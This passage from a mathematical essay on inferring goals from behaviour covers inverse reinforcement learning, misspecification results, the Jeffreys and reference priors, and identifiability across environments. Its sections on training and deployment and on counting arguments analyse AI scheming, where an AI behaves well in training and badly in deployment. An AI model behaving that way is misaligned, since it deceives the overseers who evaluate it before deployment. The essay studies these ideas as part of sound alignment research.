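All these models assume that the agent is trying to get reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. If the planner is unrestricted, any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner can produce that policy whatever the reward is.

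A less trivial case is a planner that minimises reward. An agent that maximises $R$ and an agent that minimises $-R$ act identically in every environment, so moving an agent to new environments cannot distinguish the two, though it can help with other ambiguities.

Boltzmann-rational agents already have this ambiguity if we allow negative temperatures. The policy depends on $r/\lambda$, so reversing both signs leaves it unchanged, and an agent with $\lambda < 0$ prefers actions with low value. In the restricted fork, the 61% probability that a soft-optimal agent likes coins holds only if we are certain that $\lambda$ is positive. If we allow a 10% chance that the agent is a minimiser, the probability drops to 59%, and if we allow a 50% chance, the prior on the sign of $\theta$ is even. The prior on behaviour is the same in all three cases.

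Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both adds only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some degenerate pairs are simpler still. For example, we can give the agent a reward of 1 for whatever its policy does and 0 for anything else, and pair this reward with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. This pair takes almost no code beyond the description of the policy, whereas an explanation that separates a person's real preferences from their biases has to describe both.

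The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. Still, I think the conclusion is right for the Jeffreys prior, which uses even less information than a simplicity prior. If we let the planner vary freely, all planner-reward pairs with the same policy fall into one class, and the prior on classes contains no information about goals, so we need an assumption about the planner from another source.

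### How much a wrong model matters

No real agent fits any of these models exactly, so we would like to know whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong goals.

Some errors in the observer's model of the agent are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes an optimal-value agent will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the actual agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the shape of the noise. But a soft-optimal agent can break this condition. If the coin at the fork is worthless and stopping gives a reward of $0.5\lambda$, a soft-optimal agent still goes on 55% of the time because it values the extra choice, and the observer wrongly concludes that going on is better. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee, whatever the error in the model.

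Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic result. To measure the distance between two rewards, they remove shaping and redistribution, scale what is left to a standard size, and compare the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and can be as large as 1. They prove that a model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward cannot guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards if the observed policy has any error, however small.

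Rewards that are far apart after scaling can be hard to distinguish because the agent barely prefers one action to the other. For example, in a single choice with a reward gap of $0.01\lambda$ or $-0.01\lambda$, the agent picks the first action 50.25% of the time in one case and 49.75% in the other. After scaling, the two rewards are exact opposites, at distance 1. The Fisher metric takes the weak preference into account, so their Fisher distance is only 0.01. An agent that acted on the wrong reward would lose about $0.00005\lambda$ per choice. The error does matter to someone who infers the wrong reward and then optimises it hard, since they would always pick the wrong action.

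Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5. This holds for any model in which potential shaping doesn't change the policies, in any environment where actions matter. They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities. In the house and garden example, we can build a shaping reward for a discount factor of 0.50 from a potential of 100 in the garden and 0 in the house. This reward doesn't affect the choices of an agent with that discount factor, which chooses the garden half the time when $\lambda = 1$. An agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.51 chooses the garden only 27% of the time. The behaviour classes are flat and extend for ever, so even the slight tilt caused by changing the discount factor produces a large distance far enough out.

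People may not discount exponentially. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$. They regard it as a better fit to human behaviour. In their example, with $k = 1$, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so it would rather go home. With the same reward and discounting, an agent that sticks to its plan exercises, one that doesn't foresee its change of mind pays and then goes home, and one that does foresee it never pays. Skalse and Abate show that observing such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy,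 even with unlimited data.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that, in the worst case with continuous actions, a very small change to the assumed policy can put the inferred reward parameters more than half the maximum squared distance from the truth. But the change has to affect exactly the actions in the data, and real biases are unlikely to be that specific. Their main theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by $2/c$ times the average divergence between the true policy and the assumed one, assuming strong log-concavity with constant $c$.

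The constant $c$ is a lower limit on how sharply the log-probability of every action curves as the reward parameters change. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two actions, that curvature is the Fisher information, $p(1-p)/\lambda^2$. If the reward gap is at most $\lambda$, the factor $2/c$ is about $10\lambda^2$. For gaps of up to $4\lambda$ it is about $113\lambda^2$, and without a limit on the gap it is unbounded. The assumption that $c$ is positive also fails whenever there is an invisible direction, where the curvature is zero. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a single reward fits best, but Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate that assumption.

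Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic view, but only in a limited setting. In three gridworlds, where moves went astray 30% of the time, they simulated people who underestimated the randomness or were too short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, they simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten real people, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the reward. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Because that parameter clearly affects behaviour, the experiments don't test what happens when a wrong model misidentifies which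 changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. We can therefore learn little from them about full tables of rewards.

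## How the prior changes with the environment

The Jeffreys prior over an agent's goals changes with the environment, even if the agent keeps the same goal. As Kang notes, the distribution of the runs an observer sees depends only on the start states, the transition probabilities and the policy. The Fisher metric compares these distributions, so it is defined for a particular experiment, which consists of the dynamics, the start states, the length of the runs and what the observer records.

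In the earlier fork example, the agent can stop or try a door to a room with a coin. When rewards are unrestricted, the prior depends on the experiment as follows.

| Experiment | Average probability of trying the door |
|---|---|
| The door always opens | 0.67 |
| The door opens once in a million tries | 0.67 |
| The door never opens | 0.50 |
| The door always opens, and half the runs start in the room | 0.54 |
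| The door always opens, but the observer records only the first choice | 0.50 |

If the door opens with probability $o$, the probability of visiting the room is multiplied by $o$ under every policy. Normalising removes this constant factor, so the prior is the same for every $o > 0$. At $o = 0$, the choice in the room drops out of the product, so the prior jumps. If half the runs start in the room, the observer sees many choices there even when the agent never tries the door, so trying it adds fewer distinguishable behaviours.

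If only the coin carries a reward, $\theta$, the opening probability matters even when it is positive. Let $p$ be the probability of trying the door and $q$ the probability of taking the coin once inside. The Fisher information about $\theta$ is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\left[\,p(1-p)\,o^2q^2 + p\,o\,q(1-q)\right].$$

Integrating the square root of the Fisher information gives a prior probability of 61% that the agent likes coins if the door always opens, 68% if it opens half the time, and about 94% if it opens once in a hundred tries. An agent that likes coins enough will keep trying even a very unreliable door, and the observer can see this at the fork. An agent that dislikes coins shows how much it dislikes them almost only inside the room, which it rarely enters when the door is unreliable. Nearly all the distinguishable behaviour therefore belongs to agents that like coins,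 even though the door's reliability doesn't affect how much an agent likes them.

### The likelihood principle

Statisticians have long objected to this kind of dependence. The likelihood principle holds that data bear on a parameter only through the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. *The Bayesian Way* illustrates it with two experiments that both produce 3 successes in 12 trials. One researcher planned 12 trials, and the other planned to stop at the third success. The likelihood is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ in both cases, but the one-sided p-values for $\theta = 1/2$ are 0.073 and 0.033.

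A Bayesian whose prior ignores the stopping rule reaches the same conclusion in both cases. With Jeffreys priors, the first researcher gets a posterior mean of 0.269 for $\theta$ and the second gets 0.240, because the Fisher information averages over data that could have occurred but didn't. *Rejoinder* (2009), a reply in a debate about Jeffreys's book *Theory of Probability*, calls this the standard example of how Jeffreys's construction can violate the likelihood principle. The principle is open to dispute, and *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) describes Birnbaum's 1962 proof of it as a supposed proof.

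Defenders of the Jeffreys prior can also reply that a default prior is a starting point for a particular question, such as what we can learn from this experiment, and not anyone's belief about the coin. On this view, the prior can differ between experiments because the question does. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) treats the prior in much this way. It lists dependence on the experiment among the reasons the Jeffreys prior has not been adopted everywhere, but recommends including that prior when testing whether a result is robust to the choice of prior.

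The reply works less well for goals. Suppose an observer watches an agent on Monday at a door that always opens, and on Tuesday at one that opens once in a hundred tries. The prior gives a 61% probability that the agent likes coins for Monday's experiment and 94% for Tuesday's, although the question is the same on both days. If the observer treats these as fair betting odds and learns nothing in between, we can buy a ticket from them on Monday for 0.61 that pays 1 if the agent likes coins, and sell it back on Tuesday for 0.94. The observer loses 0.33 whether or not the agent likes coins.

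The observer could avoid this by treating both days as one experiment with a single prior, but Monday's conclusions would then depend on whether the observer planned to return on Tuesday. A fixed reference set of environments would avoid both problems. However, someone would have to choose the set, and the metric doesn't determine which one to choose.

We might doubt that there is any fact about the goal beyond the behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a critique of the counting argument for scheming, calls this view goal reductionism. On this view, talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour, and the behaviour is more fundamental. A reductionist can accept both answers about liking coins. But predicting the agent's behaviour on Tuesday from Monday's observations requires one distribution that covers both days. Reductionism therefore supports using the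 Jeffreys prior as a baseline for reporting a single experiment, but it doesn't defend the prior as a belief about goals.

### Why policies need weights over states

Mathematics does not pick out a metric on policies without reference to an environment, although it nearly does so for ordinary probability distributions. By Chentsov's theorem, the uniqueness result mentioned earlier, the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only Riemannian metric that is always unchanged when details that carry no information about the agent are added to the record, such as a coin flip noted beside each action.

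A policy is a conditional distribution, with a separate distribution over actions for each state. In *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, Lebanon (2012) pointed out that Chentsov's theorem no longer applies to conditional distributions and proved a version for tables of positive numbers. In *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014) found that the refinements Lebanon used generally fail to turn policies into policies when the number of states changes, because the action probabilities in each state no longer sum to one. They instead used refinements that split a state into several copies, each with the same action probabilities as the original.

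No metric is invariant under all of these refinements. If we require invariance only under splits that give every state the same number of copies, each of $k$ states must get weight $1/k$, up to a constant. A house and a garden then get weight ½ each. If we split the house into three rooms where the agent acts identically and leave the garden whole, each of the four states gets weight ¼, so the house's total weight rises from ½ to ¾. The same change in the agent's indoor behavior is now longer under the metric, only because we described the house in more detail.

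Montúfar and colleagues restore uniqueness by giving each state a probability $\rho(s)$ and dividing it among the copies when the state is split. If the metric varies continuously with these weights, it must be a constant times

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\, g_s,$$

where $g_s$ is the Fisher metric on the agent's choice in state $s$. They conclude that the right metric depends on whether the problem supplies a natural distribution over states. In their worked example, where the aim is to raise an average payoff by following its gradient, weighting states by how often they occur gives the fastest convergence if the gaps between the best and second-best actions are similar. That is a reason to use these weights for training an agent, but it has no bearing on what we should believe about its goals.

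Their theorem treats the weights as fixed, but an agent's policy affects which states it visits. We can instead use Chentsov's original theorem, which applies to whole runs because a run is a single random outcome. Restricted to policies, the metric on runs becomes the one we used earlier, with visitation probabilities as the weights. The uniqueness therefore holds for a given choice of dynamics, start states and horizon, but doesn't determine which to choose.

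For unrestricted policies, nonzero weights that don't depend on the policy have no effect on the prior, because each one only multiplies the determinant by the constant $\rho(s)^{A-1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The weights affect the prior only through how they vary with the policy and whether any of them is zero.

### Several environments

If the observer watches the same agent in several environments, with $n_i$ independent runs in environment $i$, the Fisher matrices add:

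$$F(\theta) = \sum_i n_i F_i(\theta).$$

Each environment's term gives a step a squared length of zero or more, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. The invisible directions are therefore those that are invisible in every environment.

A second environment can distinguish many rewards that produce the same behavior in the first. The place reward gives reward for being in the garden, while the crossing reward gives reward for going out and a penalty for coming in. With a discount factor of 0.5, both lead the agent to the garden 62% of the time. If someone locks the door, an agent in the house stays there whatever it does. Under the place reward, both actions are then equivalent, so the agent tries the door half the time. Under the crossing reward as we wrote it, trying the door still gives a reward of 1, so the agent tries it 73% of the time.

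Changing the discount factor also works. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an open door, the agent chooses the garden 71% of the time under the place reward and 52% under the crossing reward.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward $r(s,a)$ but face different transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$, or different discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. Consider pairs of functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ on the states that satisfy

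$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[w(s')\right] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\left[\tilde w(s')\right]$$

for every state and action. If one of the two functions must always be constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The equation describes a change of reward that is potential shaping in both environments, so the condition rules out every shared invisible direction except the constant. There are $SA$ equations and $2S$ unknowns, so it usually holds when the environments differ enough.

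When the agent can choose its next state freely, two different discount factors are always enough. The left side of the equation is then $w(s) - \gamma w(a)$, where $a$ stands for the chosen next state, and the right side has the same form. Rearranging gives

$$w(s) - \tilde w(s) = \gamma w(a) - \tilde\gamma\tilde w(a)$$

for all $s$ and $a$, so both sides equal some constant $c$. Substituting $\tilde w = w - c$ into the right side gives $(\gamma-\tilde\gamma)\,w = (1-\tilde\gamma)\,c$, and therefore $w$ is constant.

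A small change to the dynamics removes fewer invisible directions. On the grid with 100 squares, blocking one move from a square to its neighbour adds only one constraint, that the potential be equal on those two squares, so the number of invisible directions falls from 100 to 99. The second grid needs at least 99 blocked moves that link all the squares together for the constant to be the only invisible direction left, provided that every square stays reachable and keeps at least one unaffected move.

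All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is the same function in every environment, and Ng and colleagues' cancellation works under any dynamics. If the crossing reward in the house with the locked door is given only for getting out, and not for trying, the agent tries the door half the time, just as it does under the place reward. No change to the dynamics will separate these two rewards while the discount factor stays at 0.5, but changing the discount factor will.

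In practice, the environments also need to differ in useful ways. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the sum of the information matrices to decide where to watch an expert next. One experiment used 100 random mazes with 49 squares each and three possible goals. Choosing the most informative maze each time did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze like this, a soft-optimal expert wanders uniformly at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same to it.

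### Training and deployment

Suppose we observe an AI only in training, but deployment will include situations that never arise in training. If two goals lead to the same actions in training but different actions in deployment, they differ by an invisible direction of the training metric. They are a single point in the quotient space, so the prior cannot divide probability between them. It therefore does not determine how likely the AI is to behave badly in deployment.

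Villin and colleagues bound the loss from inferring a reward in one set of environments and optimising it in another. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other part comes from reward directions that none of the original environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. In random environments with 20 states, a reward learned from 100 demonstrations in one fixed environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 new environments. Spreading the demonstrations over ten diverse environments, chosen to be informative, cut this to 0.03.

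The same problem arises when the environment contains other agents. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers planning patrols against poachers. They prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed strategy cannot guarantee that the leader will later choose a good one, even with unlimited data.

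To get a probability for deployment behaviour, we have to include deployment in the experiment. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observed runs come from deployment. Suppose $m$ parameters $u$ determine the behaviour in training and $n$ separate parameters $v$ determine the behaviour in deployment. The Fisher matrix then has two blocks:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}(1-\varepsilon)F_u(u) & 0\\ 0 & \varepsilon F_v(v)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sqrt{\det F} = (1-\varepsilon)^{m/2}\,\varepsilon^{n/2}\sqrt{\det F_u(u)}\,\sqrt{\det F_v(v)}.$$

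The factors containing $\varepsilon$ are constants, so they cancel when we normalise. Any $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same prior, whether deployment makes up half the runs or one in a trillion. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the determinant is zero, and after we remove the invisible directions nothing is left to describe deployment. (The Jeffreys formula ignores the fact that an observer with finitely many runs may never see a deployment.)

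If the AI makes one choice in deployment among $k$ distinguishable actions, its action probabilities follow the Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to ½. Suppose exactly one of the actions is good.

| Distinguishable actions | Expected probability of the good action | Chance that the AI takes it over 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.4% |
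| 10 | 10% | 0.0009% |

The expected probability of each action is $1/k$ because the prior treats all the actions alike. If the record stops distinguishing two of three bad actions, $k$ falls from 4 to 3 and the expected probability of good behaviour rises from 25% to 33%, although the AI hasn't changed. If the record contains only "good" or "bad", that probability rises to 50%. In Carlsmith's restaurant example, the Jeffreys prior likewise gives the same two answers as indifference, depending on whether the possible outcomes are restaurants or cuisines.

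Suppose next that the AI makes one choice in training, between behaving well and behaving badly, and that we deploy it only if it behaves well. If it behaves well in training with probability $p$, the deployment choice has visitation probability $\varepsilon p$. The extra factor of $p$ changes the prior on $p$ to $\mathrm{Beta}(k/2, 1/2)$, where $k$ is the number of deployment actions. The mean of this prior is $k/(k+1)$. With ten deployment actions, the AI behaves well in training 91% of the time on average, and if deployed it then takes the good action 10% of the time on average. This looks like a schemer, but we assumed nothing about plans or power. The AI usually behaves well in training because the prior favours keeping options open, as it did at the fork. It rarely takes the good action in deployment because we labelled the other nine actions bad.

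The cancellation depends on the parameters being separate. We can treat the door that always opens as training and the door that opens half the time as deployment. If the coin's weight determines the agent's behaviour at both doors, the probability that the agent likes coins moves continuously from 61% to 68% as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to 1. With a shared weight, we also learn something about deployment by watching the agent in training.

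### Counting behaviours again

The Jeffreys prior gives defenders of the counting argument a well-defined measure, which makes bad behaviour probable when most of the distinguishable deployment behaviours are bad. But this is the original count in a more technical form, so it adds no support for the argument. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes, and can even give any event a 50% chance because "either it happens or it doesn't". The Jeffreys prior doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it still depends on which outcomes are listed.

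The critics' example of four-digit addition also counts against using the prior to predict what training produces. There are 19,999 possible sums. If every unseen problem has its own parameters, the prior gives a network a 1/19,999 chance of getting each one right, however well it did in training. Real networks do far better, even though they can also represent solutions that fail on new data. The same essay describes work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on a similar task reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

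A defender might answer that we should count goals rather than behaviours. The essay mentions the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever is explanatorily fundamental. If an AI has a goal stored in one place and a general ability to pursue it, the goal explains the behaviour, so the proposal lets us be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over answers to sums. (The essay rejects both the proposal and this picture of AI.) The Jeffreys prior doesn't support this answer, because on the full reward table it spreads probability over behaviours, which on this view are effects of the goal.

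The critics can't conclude from this prior that a well-behaved AI will stay well behaved either. With separate parameters, the expected probability of good behaviour in deployment stays at $1/k$ however much good behaviour we see in training. The critics need some connection between $u$ and $v$, and the success of real networks on unseen problems is evidence that training creates such connections. Whether they extend to an AI that can tell training from deployment is an empirical question about training, which we can't answer from a metric on behaviour.

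## Reference priors and directions the data say nothing about

The case for the Jeffreys prior has so far rested on geometry. *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference* (Bernardo, 1979) instead chooses the prior under which we would expect to learn the most from unlimited data. This approach still works on the full table of rewards, where the Jeffreys formula fails because the Fisher determinant is zero, so we can ask what it implies about the directions that behaviour doesn't reveal.

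### Maximising missing information

Suppose we repeat an experiment $k$ times and call the results $x^{(k)}$. For a goal, each repetition is one run of the agent. Under a prior $p$, the information we expect to gain about the parameter $\theta$ is

$$I_k(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x^{(k)})}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

where the average covers both the parameters drawn from the prior and the data they produce. This is the mutual information between the parameter and the data. It is zero if the data could never change our beliefs, and large if we start out vague and expect to end up nearly certain.

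A reference prior is defined as the prior that maximises $I_k$ as $k$ grows without limit. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, calls the limiting quantity the missing information, because unlimited data would normally determine $\theta$ exactly. At a fixed $k$, the prior that maximises $I_k$ usually puts all its probability on finitely many points.

For a continuous parameter, $I_k$ goes to infinity under any ordinary prior, since it takes infinite information to specify a real number exactly. The 1979 paper handled this informally. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made the definition rigorous by comparing priors at each $k$ before taking the limit. A prior $\pi$ is a reference prior if, for every rival $p$,

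$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\left[I_k(\pi) - I_k(p)\right] \ge 0.$$

If the parameter space is unbounded, the condition has to hold on each of a growing sequence of bounded sets. The prior must also be permissible, which means that it gives a proper posterior for every possible data set and that restricting it to a large enough bounded set barely changes the posterior on average.

Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, give the expansion that connects this definition to Fisher information. With $d$ parameters and large $k$,

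$$I_k(p) \approx \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{k}{2\pi e} + \int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The first term is the same for every prior. If the total volume $Z = \int\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta$ is finite, the second term equals $\log Z$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from the Jeffreys prior. This divergence is zero only when $p$ is the Jeffreys prior, so the Jeffreys prior gives the largest value.

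For a single choice between two actions, $Z$ equals the number $\pi$. Over 1,000 choices, we expect to gain about 3.18 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) under the Jeffreys prior and 3.04 under a flat prior on the probability of the first action. This gap of 0.14 nats stays about the same as we observe more choices.

The expansion requires a regular model, in which the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Clarke and Barron gave conditions for it to hold with several parameters at once. An agent's behaviour meets the usual requirements after we collapse each class of rewards to a point, so the reference prior on classes is the Jeffreys prior if we maximise the information about all the parameters together. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) proves that the Jeffreys prior also maximises a generalised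 version of mutual information if we place no constraints on the prior.

We still have to decide what counts as a repetition. Kass and Wasserman discuss a time series in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise. Repeating whole series of length $T$ gives the Jeffreys prior, which depends on $T$, while letting a single series grow forever gives a different prior. For an agent that can end its own run, as at the fork, repeating whole runs is the only sensible choice, because a single run soon stops providing data.

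### Differences within a class

Write a reward as a pair $(u,v)$, where $u$ is its behaviour class and $v$ is its position within the class. Mutual information obeys a chain rule:

$$I(x;\,u,v) = I(x;\,u) + I(x;\,v\mid u).$$

Once we know the class, the position has no effect on behaviour, so the last term is zero. We therefore expect to gain the same amount of information about the reward as about its class. Maximising this information gives the Jeffreys prior on classes but doesn't constrain how we divide each class's probability among its members.

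For example, in the house and garden, the place reward and the crossing reward lead to the same behaviour, while the zero reward leads to different behaviour. As with optimal agents, the expected information approaches the entropy of the distribution over distinguishable behaviours. This entropy is 0.64 nats if each of the three rewards has probability one third. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the zero reward has probability ½ and the other two share the remaining ½. Splitting that half as 25% and 25% or as 49% and 1% gives the same value.

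The same thing happens in the explicit formula that Berger and colleagues derive for a single continuous parameter. It starts from a prior $\pi^*$ that we may choose almost arbitrarily:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{f_k(\theta)}{f_k(\theta_0)}, \qquad f_k(\theta) = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x^{(k)}\mid\theta}\left[\log\pi^*(\theta\mid x^{(k)})\right]\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is any fixed parameter value. The choice of $\pi^*$ normally doesn't matter, because enough data swamp it. If we apply the same recipe to rewards, the posterior is $\pi^*(u\mid x)\,\pi^*(v\mid u)$, and only the part for the class changes with the data. The formula then returns the Jeffreys prior on classes multiplied by $\pi^*(v\mid u)$, the distribution within classes that we put in at the start.

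Permissibility rules out a flat conditional prior over all the potentials that we could add to a reward. The potentials extend to infinity, so this prior is improper. According to *The Bayesian Way*, an improper joint prior gives a proper posterior only if the conditional prior for the parameters that the data can't identify is proper. With the flat prior, the posterior would therefore remain improper however much behaviour we observed. Permissibility still allows any proper distribution within the classes.

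Whichever one we choose, data from the same experiment will never change it:

$$p(v\mid u,x) = p(v\mid u).$$

Someone who thinks the place reward is nine times as probable as the crossing reward will still think so after watching a million choices. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the limiting distribution for many such models. In the limit, the data determine a region of possible parameters, and the prior alone determines the distribution inside it.

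We can still appear to learn about an invisible quantity if the prior ties it to a visible one. Suppose the reward is $\theta_1$ times the place reward plus $\theta_2$ times the crossing reward, and we give the two weights independent standard normal priors. We can learn only the sum of the weights from behaviour. If we learn that the sum is 2, our estimate of $\theta_1$ rises from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71, but our beliefs about the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ don't change. If we had given $\theta_1$ a prior variance of 9, the same data would have raised our estimate to 1.8. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) studies this effect in general and shows that, in some models, a suitable prior can even make such a parameter identifiable. This is a reason to check how much of an inferred reward comes from the prior.

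### Putting some parameters first

Bernardo didn't recommend maximising the information about all parameters together. His method separates the parameter of interest, $\omega$, from the nuisance parameters, $\eta$, which affect the data but aren't what we want to know. First we hold $\omega$ fixed and find the reference prior for $\eta$. Next we average the model over that prior, which leaves a model that depends only on $\omega$. We then find the reference prior for $\omega$ in this simpler model, and the joint prior is the product

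$$\pi(\omega,\eta) = \pi(\omega)\,\pi(\eta\mid\omega).$$

*Ordered group reference priors with application to the multinomial problem* (Berger and Bernardo, 1992) extends the method to any number of groups of parameters, ordered by how much they matter for the inference.

An old problem due to Neyman and Scott shows why statisticians wanted reference priors. Suppose we measure many objects twice each, with the same unknown error variance $\sigma^2$. Every object has its own unknown mean, so each new object adds a nuisance parameter. As the number of objects grows, the estimate of the variance under the Jeffreys prior for all the parameters together converges to $\sigma^2/2$, half the true value. It converges to $\sigma^2$ under the reference prior that treats the variance as the parameter of interest and the means as nuisance parameters.

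In some models the order makes no difference. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, state a theorem for Fisher matrices that are diagonal and whose $i$-th entry factorises as

$$F_{ii}(\theta) = f_i(\theta_i)\,g_i(\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for all the parameters except $\theta_i$. If we take the parameters one at a time, in any order, the reference prior is

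$$\pi(\theta) \propto \prod_i\sqrt{f_i(\theta_i)}.$$

The Jeffreys prior would also include the factors $\sqrt{g_i}$. The ordered prior omits them because each $g_i$ is constant when the other parameters are held fixed, so normalising removes it.

One of their examples has the same mathematics as the fork. Items take a test, which each passes with probability $\theta_1$, and those that pass take a second test, which each passes with probability $\theta_2$. The second test gives information about $\theta_2$ only when an item reaches it, so the Fisher matrix entry for $\theta_2$ contains a factor of $\theta_1$. The prior from the theorem omits this factor and makes $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independent, each with a $\mathrm{Beta}(1/2,1/2)$ distribution. Berger and colleagues recommend it as the overall prior for the model. At the fork, $\theta_1$ is the probability of going on to the room and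 $\theta_2$ is the probability of taking the coin there. The mean of $\theta_1$ is 2/3 under the Jeffreys prior and 1/2 under the ordered prior.

The argument extends to any environment if the policy can differ between steps. Put the action probabilities for each state and time in a group of their own. The Fisher matrix for a group is the visitation probability $d_t(s)$ times the matrix for a single choice. How often the agent reaches state $s$ at time $t$ depends on its earlier choices and not on what it does when it gets there, so $d_t(s)$ plays the part of $g_i$ and disappears:

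$$\pi(\text{policy}) \propto \prod_{t,s}\prod_a \pi_t(a\mid s)^{-1/2}.$$

Each reachable state and time gets an independent Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to ½. In the example where action $a$ leads to $n$ further choices and action $b$ ends the run, the probability of $a$ then follows $\mathrm{Beta}(1/2,1/2)$, with mean ½, for every $n$. This removes the apparent preference for keeping options open that came from the Jeffreys mean of $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

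Both priors maximise expected information, but about different things. With ten later choices and many runs, we would expect to gain about 5.5 nats more in total under the Jeffreys prior than under the ordered one. We would expect to gain 6.5 nats more about the later choices, because the agent reaches them more often, and 0.9 nats less about the choice between $a$ and $b$. The larger total is not much use if we mainly want to know whether the agent keeps going.

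The theorem doesn't cover an agent that must use the same policy at every step and can return to a state. In the house and garden example, the number of times we see the agent in the garden depends on how readily it leaves, so the Fisher matrix no longer factorises. Over long runs, putting the house first gives a different prior from putting the garden first.

### Which comparison comes first

The Jeffreys prior is the same in any smooth coordinates, but the ordered prior can change if we choose a different parameter of interest. It stays the same if we only express the same parameter of interest on another scale, or replace the nuisance parameter with another one that completes the description.

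At the fork, the odds between any two of the three runs (stopping, taking the coin and leaving it) tell us the difference between their rewards. Suppose we are most interested in the difference between runs $i$ and $j$. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent does $i$, given that it does one of the two, and let $z$ be the probability of the remaining run. The Fisher matrix for $(w,z)$ is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{1-z}{w(1-w)} & 0\\[2ex] 0 & \dfrac{1}{z(1-z)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

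This factorises, so $w$ and $z$ are independent and each follows $\mathrm{Beta}(1/2,1/2)$. The run we left out of the comparison has an average probability of ½, and the other two have ¼ each.

| Difference in reward that comes first | Average probability of going on | Chance that the agent stops in most runs | Chance that it takes the coin in most runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one group, Jeffreys prior) | 0.67 | 29% | 29% |
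| Taking the coin and leaving it | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |
| Taking the coin and stopping | 0.75 | 20% | 20% |
| Stopping and leaving the coin | 0.75 | 20% | 50% |

By the theorem, we can put either $w$ or $z$ first, but it doesn't determine which of the three pairs to use. Grouping by state and time gives the same prior as comparing taking the coin with leaving it, because those are the two actions in the room. Someone who thinks about goals instead of rooms might well start from another comparison, and could conclude that the agent goes on three quarters of the time.

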